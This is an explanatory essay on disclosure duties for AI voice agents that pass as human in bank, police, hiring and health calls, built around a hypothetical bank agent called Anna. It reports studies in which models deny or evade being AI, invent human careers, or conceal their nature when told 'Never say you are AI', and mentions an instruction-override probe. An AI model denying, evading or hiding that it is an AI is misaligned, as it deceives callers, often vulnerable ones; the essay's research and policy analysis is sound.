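# Disclosure duties for AI voices that pass as human in high-stakes calls

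## Voice agents and the calls in which it matters who is speaking

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation in real time, whether it places the call or answers it. Recruiters, debt collectors and police departments now use voice agents for phone work their staff used to do. The agent passes as human when the person on the line takes it for one. This can happen without anyone lying, if the voice sounds human and the subject never comes up. It may not matter much for a restaurant booking, but it matters more in a high-stakes call, one that can affect a person's health, safety, money, job, legal position or vote. The dispute is over whether those who use voice agents in such calls have to say that the voice is an AI.

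A voice agent usually involves two organisations. The deployer is the organisation the agent speaks for. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. One organisation can be both. Ankeney (2026), in *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, reported that an agent named "Ashley", built on technology from Axon, would answer the non-emergency line of the police in Boulder, Colorado. In this case, the police department is the deployer and Axon is the provider.

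### How a voice agent works

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a voice agent. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) generates a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into audio. A separate component detects when the caller's turn is over. In the other design, a single native speech model does all of this, from incoming audio to outgoing audio. Some of these models can listen and talk at the same time.

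A cascade leaves a written record at each stage, so an engineer can find where a call went wrong. But the delays from each stage add up, and tone of voice is lost once speech becomes text. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that integrated models keep more of the information in the sound, but their internal decisions are harder to see.

Either kind can also take actions. The language model calls tools, which are commands to other software, to look up a booking, register an agreement or block a card. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional guess about what the caller meant becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that a machine can carry out. The agent can freely revise its guess before that point, but afterwards something in the world may depend on it.

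Speed is a large part of sounding human. Across ten languages, the most frequent gap between one speaker's turn and the next is between 0 and 200 milliseconds, so people must plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured how quickly machines reply, using a program that played a haulier in a Spanish freight negotiation with two cascades and GPT-Live, a native speech model from OpenAI. The median wait for a substantive answer was about 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds with the cascades, and a tool call added roughly another second. These waits are more than ten times the usual human gap, and they exclude any delay from the telephone network. But by its own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds, and most of the remaining wait was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. *ChipChat* (Likhomanenko, Bai and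 colleagues at Apple, 2025) had already brought a cascade's response time on a desktop computer under one second by redesigning its architecture and the way it streams speech.

The same experiment also found a problem with spoken consent. Listeners say "ok" and "uh-huh" to show that they are following, not that they agree. With their default settings, the two cascades stopped at almost every such sound and often treated it as an answer. In 3 of 15 calls with one cascade and 2 of 15 with the other, the software recorded a deal after the haulier had said "ok" while the agent was still talking. This never happened with GPT-Live. These are small counts from one speaker's recordings, and Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test them statistically, but they are a concern for anyone who wants a voice agent to freeze bank accounts on a spoken yes. The cascades also got about 13% of spoken amounts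 wrong, against 3% for GPT-Live.

Other features that make an agent sound human are easier to add. Somebody chooses its first name, its opening line, and whether it says "one second..." while a tool runs, since a short filler can soften a long wait. The agent normally speaks first. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for the language models inside cascades, has the model open every call because a phone agent greets a caller or introduces itself to the person it has rung. The opening line is therefore an obvious place for a deployer to disclose that the agent is an AI.

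### Google Duplex and the first dispute

The public argument began with Google's announcement of Duplex on 8 May 2018. The system phoned businesses to book appointments for users of Google Assistant. At the company's developer conference, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. In one recording, which Quartz transcribed, the voice asked for an appointment "between 10am and, uh, 12pm" and filled a gap with "Mm-hmm".

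Google's engineers had added these sounds on purpose. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that the "hmm"s and "uh"s covered the joins between pieces of synthetic speech and signalled that the system was still processing, as they do when a person gathers their thoughts. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural. The engineers also tuned the timing. The system could respond to a simple "hello?" in under 100 milliseconds by using a faster, less reliable model, usually with a more hesitant reply to compensate. After a complicated sentence, it sometimes helped to add delay. The announcement was vague about disclosure. Leviathan and Matias called transparency a key part of the service, but they promised only to make the intent of the call clear and did not commit to telling people that the caller was a machine.

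The conference audience cheered, but many others did not. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected both that Google had not disclosed the bot and that it had added the "ummm" and "aaah" "to deceive the human on the other end". These are separate complaints, because a system can say it is a bot and still hesitate, or speak in a flat robotic voice without disclosing what it is.

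Google answered the first on 10 May, when, according to Fortune (2018), it said that it was designing the feature with disclosure built in. Montgomery, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, asked whether Google meant to reveal that an AI was calling, that it might be recording, or something else, and the company declined to elaborate. By late June, Google had demonstrated a version of Duplex that opened with "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call," as Nakashima (2018) reported in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*. This is up-front disclosure, in which the person hears at the start of the call, without having to ask, that the voice is an AI. The weaker alternative is on-request disclosure, in which the person learns this only if they ask.

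Duplex kept its hesitations, and after identifying itself to an Associated Press reporter who was playing a restaurant employee, it went straight on with "Um, can I book a table". Scott Huffman, a vice president of engineering at Google, defended the design by saying that people had hung up on an early, stilted prototype and that the success rate rose with every step towards a more natural sound. "We're not trying to trick people," he told reporters. This is the company's own account of its product, and it doesn't explain why the success rate rose. People may have found the better voice easier to follow, or they may have been more patient because they thought a person was speaking.

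The reporter's test also showed that disclosure can help people ask for an alternative, because they know what is calling. When the reporter objected to being recorded, Duplex offered to call back on an unrecorded line. Within minutes a human operator called, completed the booking and took the restaurant off the list for future calls.

Duplex could only book tables and haircuts or check opening hours, but its successors can do more. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes an agent that phones businesses for paying subscribers to book appointments and negotiate their bills. According to the article, the subscriber is legally responsible for the calls.

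### Calls the agent places and calls it answers

In those cases a consumer's machine calls a business. The harder cases mostly involve an institution's machine and a private person, and it matters which of them placed the call. Someone who phones a police department has chosen the number and the time and knows whom they have reached, even if they do not know whether a person or a machine has answered. The recipient of a call has none of this knowledge and must rely on the voice and what it says.

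Debt collection relies on outbound calls. A security flaw revealed their scale in 2026, when a researcher found that a key in the web page code of Credit Nirvana, an AI debt collection platform in India, gave access to 315,000 call recordings. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) also reports that a second flaw exposed 6.6 million accounts on the company's main platform.

The evidence that banks use voice agents to check for fraud is a vendor's own claim. In an announcement that MEXC carried, Gradient Labs says its agent contacts bank customers by text, email and voice to confirm suspicious transactions and gather context. Criminals make similar calls. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes attackers who use synthetic audio to pose as banks, payment processors or the police and obtain account details. The person who answers therefore can't be sure whether the call is really from the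 bank or whether the caller is human. A disclosure rule settles only the second question, because a fraudster can truthfully say "I am an AI assistant" and still lie about representing the bank.

*Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender and Self-Disclosure* examines AI voice assistants in the follow-up calls that Chinese hospitals make to women after childbirth. The hospitals want patients to talk openly about their experience of care, so the study looks at how the assistant's gender and manner affect what patients reveal about themselves. Both the patient's health and the personal information she discloses are at stake in these calls.

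Among the calls that voice agents answer, those to emergency centres are the clearest case, although so far the agents take the routine calls. At Lake County 911 in Indiana, an agent named "AVA" handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The centre for the Salt Lake valley set 4 December 2026 as the launch date for a similar assistant, and trained dispatchers will continue to handle 911 calls, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. This division depends on callers choosing the right number, and someone who rings the non-emergency line about a smell of gas may not know that it is an emergency.

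Public benefits lines also belong here, but the evidence for them is thinner. *MTVA-Bench* includes a simulated government service line in which the caller asks for verification before confirming her identity. The simulation suggests that developers have this use in mind, but it isn't evidence that any agency has deployed a voice agent this way.

A job interview fits neither group neatly, because the applicant has an invitation and expects a conversation. It is also the setting of the best-documented deployment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel followed 70,000 applicants for real jobs whom the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions assigned at random to human or AI interviewers. Human recruiters then made the decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, the agent disclosed at the start of each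 interview that it was an AI. So a voice agent can disclose this up front and still do its job well. The experiment does not show whether the agent would have done better or worse without disclosure, since it disclosed in every interview.

In political canvassing, the recent examples are text messages. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that companies have trained to sound like a candidate and that talk with thousands of potential voters at once, learning what each voter wants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* adds that campaigns sometimes use the messages to persuade voters as well as to listen to them. To move from texts to voice calls, a campaign would only need to add a speech recogniser and a synthesiser, because the middle stage of a cascade already works in text.

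### The case of Anna

The arguments about disclosure are easier to test on a single case. Anna, a bank's voice agent (unrelated to PSG's interviewer of the same name), phones a 74-year-old customer about a suspicious payment and asks her to confirm some details and agree to a freeze on her account. The customer does both without asking whether Anna is a person or being told that it is an AI.

Suppose also that the bank is genuine, the payment does look odd, and everything Anna says is true. Then nobody has defrauded the customer. If something is wrong with the call, it is that the bank didn't disclose that Anna is an AI, and used a first name and a human-sounding voice that made the omission easy to miss.

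She may never ask. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 people in Britain and found that 62.6% had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. In a second part of the study, participants from 49 countries read or heard the last turn of a conversation and gave the words they would use next to find out. They asked directly in only 31% of the replies. In others, they asked something personal, such as whether the speaker was married, or set a small test. Another 37% of the replies contained no explicit probe. Some of these participants misread the task, while others looked for confirmation in the context or broke off the conversation. Unlike the participants, a customer worried about a suspicious payment has not been told to find out, so on-request disclosure would do little for her.

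Three variants each change one thing. In the first, the customer phones the bank about the payment and Anna answers, so the customer at least knows she has reached the bank. In the second, a hospital's agent calls a newly discharged patient about symptoms and medicines instead of money. In the third, the customer asks, "Are you a real person?" and Anna replies that it is calling from the fraud team and wants to secure her account.

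The third variant can occur without anyone at the bank intending to deceive. *REALITYTEST* put direct questions to six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction either way about disclosure. The models admitted to being AI in between 10% and 57% of cases, depending on the model. A deployer that wants evasion can get it by adding one sentence. "Never say you are AI" cut disclosure to between 3% and 27% even in the models that had done best.

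The case raises questions about consent, trust and accountability. The customer agreed to the freeze without knowing that Anna was software, and it is unclear whether that undermines her consent. If she later finds out from her grandson, she may trust the bank less, and other people may become less trusting of phone calls. If the freeze was a mistake and her rent payment bounces, it is unclear who is accountable, because she would be complaining to the branch about someone who doesn't work there.

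## What it means for a machine to pass as human

Whether an AI voice passes as human depends only on what the person on the line believes, while lying and deceiving depend on what someone else says, knows or wants. If the bank's customer believes Anna is human, Anna has passed, whatever the bank intended. A deployer can also lie to a customer about its agent even if the customer doesn't believe the lie.

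An AI agent can pass as human in four ways. The bank can stay silent and have Anna talk only about the payment. It can give the agent a misleading design, such as a human name or an invented career. Anna can evade the question when the customer asks if it is an AI, or flatly deny being one. All four can leave the customer believing that Anna is human, but most of them are not lies under the usual philosophical definition.

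### Lies, deception and harmless silence

Under the traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement is a lie even if nobody believes it.

Deception is broader than lying. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* presents Ellin's view that a person can deceive by making a true but misleading statement, by acting in a way that gives a false impression, or by deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. Ellin allows that deception can be inadvertent, but when it is deliberate, the deceiver wants someone to draw the false conclusion.

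On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so there are no lies of omission. The bank hasn't lied in the original call, where the customer never asks whether Anna is an AI and Anna never tells her. Whether the bank has deceived her depends on why it didn't disclose this. If it left out the disclosure because it expected customers to cooperate more readily with a person, it wanted her to conclude falsely that Anna was one, and the deception is deliberate. If nobody at the bank thought about disclosure, she may still be mistaken, but the bank didn't set out to mislead her. If the bank wrote to her last month about its new AI caller and she remembers the letter, the silence doesn't mislead her, so it isn't deception either.

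The customer might also be worried about the payment and never wonder who or what is speaking. In that case, failing to tell her that the voice is an AI keeps her from learning the truth without giving her a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as deception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the dispute. It may not matter much on the telephone, because most people who hear a human-sounding voice probably assume without thinking that a human is speaking, and an unexamined assumption can still be false.

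Design is harder to classify. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer makes no statement, so on the traditional definition she can't be lying, although she may well be deceiving people. The same is true of a wig, a false limp, or Anna's human-sounding voice and its "um". The name is closer to a lie because "This is Anna" is a statement, but it is true if Anna is what the bank calls its software. If the bank scripts Anna to say that it has worked on the fraud team for eleven years, the bank has lied, even if nobody mentions AI, because it knows the claim is false and wants the customer to believe it.

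The third variant of the case tests evasion. When the customer asks, Anna talks about the fraud team instead, and everything she says is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter, a truthful statement meant to deceive. It isn't a lie on the traditional definition, though some philosophers think that deliberately implying something you believe to be false is also lying. Anna's reply works like Mary's, because a customer will probably hear "I'm from the fraud team" as a yes. Other evasions mislead nobody. If Anna said "I can't answer that", for example, the customer would have a good reason to hang up.

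### Who lies when the software denies being an AI

If Anna says "Yes, I'm a real person", the statement is false and the listener is likely to believe it. But the traditional definition of lying also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and intend to deceive, and it is not obvious that Anna believes or intends anything. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) review objections to the idea that a chatbot can assert something: it may not understand its own sentences, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of what its listener thinks, or be subject to the norms that govern assertion. They conclude that some chatbots are edge cases, capable of what they call "proto-assertion". According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers now argue that a liar need not intend to deceive, but dropping that requirement still leaves the question of whether Anna believes anything.

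Treating the bank as the speaker is simpler. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel, who imagines a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl says the words, but the request is her father's, and Nickel thinks machines can speak for people or companies in the same way. Williams and Bayne object that this needs a clear principal, someone in the father's position, and that typical conversations with chatbots lack one. In Anna's call, the principal is the bank. The traditional definition also allows a person to lie to other people through a machine. The encyclopedia's example is a customer who enters false answers at a bank's ATM, and a bank could lie to its customer in the same way.

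Whether the denial is a lie depends on how it came about. If the bank scripted it, the bank lied. If the bank told the model "never say you are AI", it didn't choose the words, but it did intend to keep the truth from the customer, which is at least deliberate deception. The case is harder to classify if the bank only told the model to be Anna from the fraud team and the model produced the denial without being told to. The customer has heard a falsehood, but nobody at the bank had any belief or intention about that sentence, so there may be no liar. Ellin's inadvertent deception fits this case best, but it is hard to keep calling the denial inadvertent once the bank's staff have listened to the recordings and left the instructions unchanged.

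*Truthful AI* (2021) raises the same difficulty for AI in general. Legal penalties and social censure for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and it is unclear how to apply them when an AI system generates the falsehood. *Truthful AI* proposes writing rules for indirect responsibility.

Under a ban on lying, the bank could still mislead the customer. It could choose not to disclose that Anna is an AI, keep the name and the "um", and have her answer the direct question with a true remark about the fraud team. So a disclosure duty has to cover the customer's false belief however it arose.

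### Whether listeners can hear the difference

A disclosure duty would matter less if people could recognise a synthetic voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that they can't reliably do this without help. Much of the recent evidence comes from voice clones, synthetic copies of a particular person's voice.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' commercial tool and played 300 listeners a mixture of real and cloned clips. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so they may do better on a call from a bank, which lasts longer than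 the clips' average of about five seconds. In a separate task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged a clone and its original to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. That is a worry for anyone who gets a call from a supposed relative asking for money, though a customer who hears an unfamiliar voice has no original to compare it with.

A deployer can use a clone of a real person's voice or a generic AI voice, which software generates without copying a particular speaker. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, using three experiments with 50 British listeners each. In the two experiments that included clones, listeners labelled the clones human 58% and 70% of the time, against 62% and 72% for real people, and neither difference was statistically significant. They labelled the generic voices human only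 about 40% of the time.

These percentages mix two things: how well listeners can hear a difference, and how ready they are to answer "human" in the first place. Signal detection theory separates them with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of human voices that a listener calls human, F is the share of synthetic voices they call human, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If the shares are equal, d′ is zero and the listener can't tell human voices from synthetic ones, however often they say "human". In Lavan and colleagues' first pair of experiments, d′ was 1.30 for the generic voices. For the clones it was 0.10, which was not significantly above zero. So the bank's choice of voice affects whether Anna passes.

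These numbers may not apply directly to phone calls, for two reasons. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and noises from all the recordings and chose human readings without stumbles, so the people may have sounded less human than usual. Listeners' answers also depended on which other voices they heard. They judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when these were mixed with generic voices, but only 62% of the time when they were mixed with clones, perhaps because hearing very good fakes made listeners doubt every voice. Anna's customer hears only one voice and can't compare it with others.

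The experiment closest to Anna's call is also the smallest. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. Human speakers read eight of the calls, and synthetic voices read the same scripts for the other eight. Participants got 37.5% right, but that figure counts "unsure" answers as errors. A better measure is d′, which captures how well they could tell the two kinds of voice apart, and it was about zero. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human ones. Sixteen of the 22 thought a calm synthetic voice reading a bank-fraud script was a person, and 15 thought a man reading the same script urgently was an AI.

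The reasons participants gave help explain this. Some treated "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a person, but the scripts put the same "um" into both versions. Google's engineers had added such sounds to Duplex eight years earlier. Others assumed from context that a call from a bank would be automated. With 22 listeners and two speakers of each kind, the exact percentages don't mean much, but listeners mistook AI voices for people and people for AI, as also happened in the study by Barrington and colleagues.

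Training has so far shown little sign of helping listeners identify synthetic voices. The nine participants in Bhatti and colleagues' study who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

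The evidence on the other side comes from whole conversations. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in conversations, usually 20 to 60 seconds long, with nine speech-to-speech systems. In an online game that mixed these dialogues with conversations between people, 397 players made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their regular rhythm, misplaced stress, missing hesitations, weak emotional expression and artificial manner distinguished them from people.

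These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. A clip of someone reading a sentence tests the synthesiser, while a dialogue also tests whether the agent reacts like a person. Li and colleagues made it easier for the machines to pass by evening out the pauses and discarding dialogues in which a system said it was an AI, but the players were trying to detect machines, which made it harder. The systems are also old for this field. The players had finished by September 2025, and one of the systems was GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. The result is good evidence that a convincing voice was not enough to pass as human in 2025, but weak evidence about an agent that a bank would deploy now.

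It is also unclear how well a 74-year-old would do. In the game, younger players did better than older ones, and the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but their participants were 35 on average, so their result is weak evidence about people in their seventies. In all four experiments the listeners knew that some of the voices were synthetic, whereas the customer has had no such warning and is thinking about her money.

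### What people ask when they are unsure

If she does become suspicious, she can ask whether she is talking to an AI. *REALITYTEST*, the British government study that found that uncertainty about AI callers is common, has the best evidence on how people ask. Its survey respondents were representative of the British population, and about 10% of the experiences they described involved a bank. In the second part of the study, 784 people wrote or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish or French.

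Participants asked the question directly in 31% of replies and made no explicit probe in 37%. They asked about the speaker's life or role in 18.0% and set a test, such as requesting a video call, in 10.7%. In 3.2%, they tried to exploit a known weakness of language models, for instance by telling the speaker to ignore its instructions and produce a pancake recipe.

The situation predicted how people tried to find out whether they were talking to a machine better than their language or whether they were typing or talking. They asked directly most often in commercial settings and least often in deceptive ones such as scams. They also tended to avoid asking directly on dating apps, probably because a real match might take offence. A bank customer may also hesitate to ask "Are you a real person?" because the question would be rude if a person had called.

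The 31% figure may be too high for Anna's customer. Participants with more AI experience asked directly more often, and most participants in every language group used AI daily.

### What the models answer

Seventeen text models answered the same direct questions as the six speech models, and another model sorted the answers into explicit disclosures, ambiguous replies and claims to be human. The text models disclosed in 8% to 92% of cases, compared with 10% to 57% for the speech models. These rates don't distinguish ambiguous replies from claims to be human, so a model that disclosed 10% of the time may have mostly evaded the question in the other 90% of cases rather than lied.

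Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often in text, and Google's models were among the lowest in both text and speech. Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of text cases and its GPT-5.1 in 86%. But the wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. In speech, differences between questions accounted for 37% of the variation in disclosure, and differences between models for only 10%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time for some phrasings, so if two customers asked Anna the same thing in different words, only one might get a truthful answer.

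Instructions also affected how often models disclosed that they were AI. The researchers tested the three best text models and the three best speech models with different instructions. With no role to play, the models disclosed in 75% to 91% of cases. With a role, this fell to between 52% and 78%, and it fell further when the instructions added "Always stay in character." An order never to admit being an AI had the largest effect, leaving every model below 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to under 5% with that order.

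*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same weakness with a simpler method. The researchers wrote 20 direct questions in English and put them to six text models, two of which they also tested by voice. Most models disclosed almost every time when their instructions said only that they were helpful assistants. When told to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most of the text models disclosed less than 50% of the time. When told to hide being an AI, every text model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to counter that order still left disclosure under 25%.

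Both studies tested direct questions, which most of the people in *REALITYTEST* did not ask. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested something closer to the indirect questions. Diep gave 16 models the roles of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician, and asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. The models revealed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of their answers when they had no professional role, but in 36.2% when they had one. Some invented a past, including one "neurosurgeon" that described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

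The financial adviser, the role closest to Anna's, did best of the four, with 60.1% across all the questions but only 35.4% on the first. A customer is unlikely to ask four questions in a row about how Anna learned its job.

The three studies differ in ways that make it unsafe to compare their percentages directly.

| | *REALITYTEST* | Gausen and colleagues | Diep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 text, 6 speech | 6 text, 2 of them also by voice | 16, text only |
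| Scale | More than 1.7 million graded answers | 7,000 text cases or 42,000 voice cases per model | 19,200 answers in the main study |
| Questions | Direct questions from members of the public, in five languages | 20 direct questions from researchers, in English | Four questions about expertise, none of them "Are you an AI?" |
| Roles | Service agents, companions and scammers | Named characters | Professionals with human careers |
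| Counts as disclosure | Explicit statement only | Explicit statement only | Any direct or indirect acknowledgement |

Nobody asked the models in Diep's study what they were, so his 36.2% does not measure how often models lie in answer to that question. His instructions also told the models that they had human careers, so the invented residency partly followed from the role he had assigned. On the other hand, he counted a passing mention of "my training data" as disclosure, which the other two studies might have graded as ambiguous. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text, but the four models that *REALITYTEST* tested both ways disclosed slightly less often in speech. *REALITYTEST* used different questions for speech and text, so the medium may not be the reason for the gap.

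The studies agree that a model's behaviour as a plain assistant does little to predict its behaviour as Anna. They also suggest that a deployer who wants disclosure can increase it. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The specific sentence worked much better for some models than for others, and one disclosed less often with it. It also had to overcome only a role, whereas Gausen and colleagues' similar sentence had to compete with a direct order to conceal, and mostly failed. A bank that wants Anna to answer truthfully therefore has to write the right instruction and test it, whereas getting her to answer untruthfully takes almost no effort.

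### Why a duty to answer is not enough

On-request disclosure works only if the person on the line suspects something, asks in words the agent recognises, and gets a truthful answer. About a third of the spoken replies in *REALITYTEST* asked directly, and the speech models disclosed in 10% to 57% of those cases. As a rough illustration rather than a forecast, multiplying the two suggests that between 3% and 19% of people would learn the truth by asking directly once. The share could be higher in practice, because an indirect question sometimes brings out the truth, people can ask again, and a legal duty would give deployers a reason to fix their agents' answers. It could also be lower, because the people in the study were told to find out and real customers are not.

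Better models would solve only part of the problem. Even if Anna answered truthfully every time, in any language and however the customer phrased the question, the customer in the original call would be no better off, because she never asked. A law requiring the bank to answer wouldn't help her either, since it can't make a customer wonder whether she is talking to a machine.

Gausen and colleagues favour disclosure on request, but they concede that in the most dangerous situations people may never consider that they could be talking to an AI. They argue that a truthful answer when someone asks is a minimum that should hold everywhere. A deployer can remove a label from a screen, and a phone call has no screen, but a truthful answer trained into the model should be harder to remove. Fraudsters would have to risk being asked or work to suppress the answer. Gausen and colleagues also consider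 a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always make a system identify itself. They reject it because it protects only people who know the phrase, and because attackers would know exactly what to disable.

Gausen and colleagues' main reason for waiting until someone asks is that reminders spoil role-play. That is a good reason for an app for talking to fictional characters, but it doesn't apply to Anna, because nobody wants immersion in a call about a suspicious payment. They also don't offer disclosure on request as a replacement for other notices. They count a spoken opening such as "You are speaking with an automated system" among the measures that help people who would not think to ask.

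A duty to answer people who ask whether they are speaking to a machine also raises a problem of fairness. *REALITYTEST* found that people with more experience of AI are more likely to ask, and Li and colleagues found that they are also better at recognising a machine. If both findings hold, the duty gives the least help to those who need it most, such as a 74-year-old who has never used a chatbot.

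Utah's on-request rule and the European requirement to answer truthfully when asked are still worth having for the third variant of the case, in which the customer asks. Neither would require disclosure in the original call.

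## How people behave when they are told the voice is an AI

If the bank's voice agent, Anna, opened with "I'm an AI assistant calling from your bank", some customers would hang up, some would ask for a person, and others would carry on as before. To measure how disclosure changes these reactions, a researcher needs to use the same agent in every call and randomly choose the calls in which it discloses that it is an AI. Few experiments do this. More of them compare an AI caller with a human one, but those callers also differ in what they say and how well they say it. Such a comparison can help a bank decide whether to buy a voice agent, but it can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

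### Selling loans and filling trucks

The largest effect comes from an early field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to highly structured sales calls from either workers or a voice chatbot. Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, explains that the company was an online lender in Asia and that the calls offered reliable borrowers a loan renewal on terms that expired after 24 hours. Some customers spoke to workers ranked in the company's top fifth by performance, some to workers in the bottom fifth, and the rest to the chatbot, which either never said it was a machine or said so at one of three points in the call.

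When the chatbot did not disclose that it was an AI, it sold as well as the top workers and four times as well as the bottom ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%. Later papers correctly repeat this figure as about 80%, but it is a relative fall. If the chatbot had sold to 20 in every 100 customers without disclosing, it would have sold to about 4 with disclosure, roughly the same as the weakest workers.

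Hang-ups explain only part of the drop in purchases. Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure. If everyone else had bought at the old rate, purchases would have fallen by about 56%. They fell by about 80%, so the customers who stayed must have bought less than half as often as before (0.203 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.46). This calculation is rough because it ignores people who hung up on the chatbot that made no disclosure, but Luo and colleagues also found that the effect remained when they accounted for hang-ups. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot.

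Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found something similar in a game without voices (*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, 2019). People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain in any one round by not cooperating. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers told each participant, truthfully or falsely, which it was. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what the participant believes about the partner. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot. Playing many rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove their bias against it. The game differs greatly from a call about a bank account, but it shows that belief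 alone can change how people treat a partner.

A later experiment on telephone calls found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. The chatbot described a load, asked whether the driver could take it, and left the price to a human. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the share of drivers who responded from roughly 85% to 74% in the fitted model. Drivers heard the disclosure only after picking up, so the drop presumably came from people who hung up or said nothing.

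The company may have lost very little by this. In Xu, Dai and Yan's online appendix, disclosure had no significant effect on the length of the call or on whether the driver intended to accept the load. Intention rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points either way. Perhaps the drivers who dropped out would have turned the load down anyway, since a driver who needs work can hear about a load as well from a machine as from a person.

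### Job interviews and late payments

Two other field experiments varied only the use of AI. Neither had the same agent disclose in some calls and stay silent in others.

In the interview experiment, the AI first disclosed that it was an AI, then told applicants that a human recruiter would make the decision. Jabarian and Henkel ran the experiment in the Philippines between March and June 2025, with applicants for entry-level customer service jobs. They assigned 40,103 applications to the AI and 13,557 to human recruiters. The AI's interviews led to offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for interviews by recruiters, and covered more topics on average (6.8 compared with 5.5). In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

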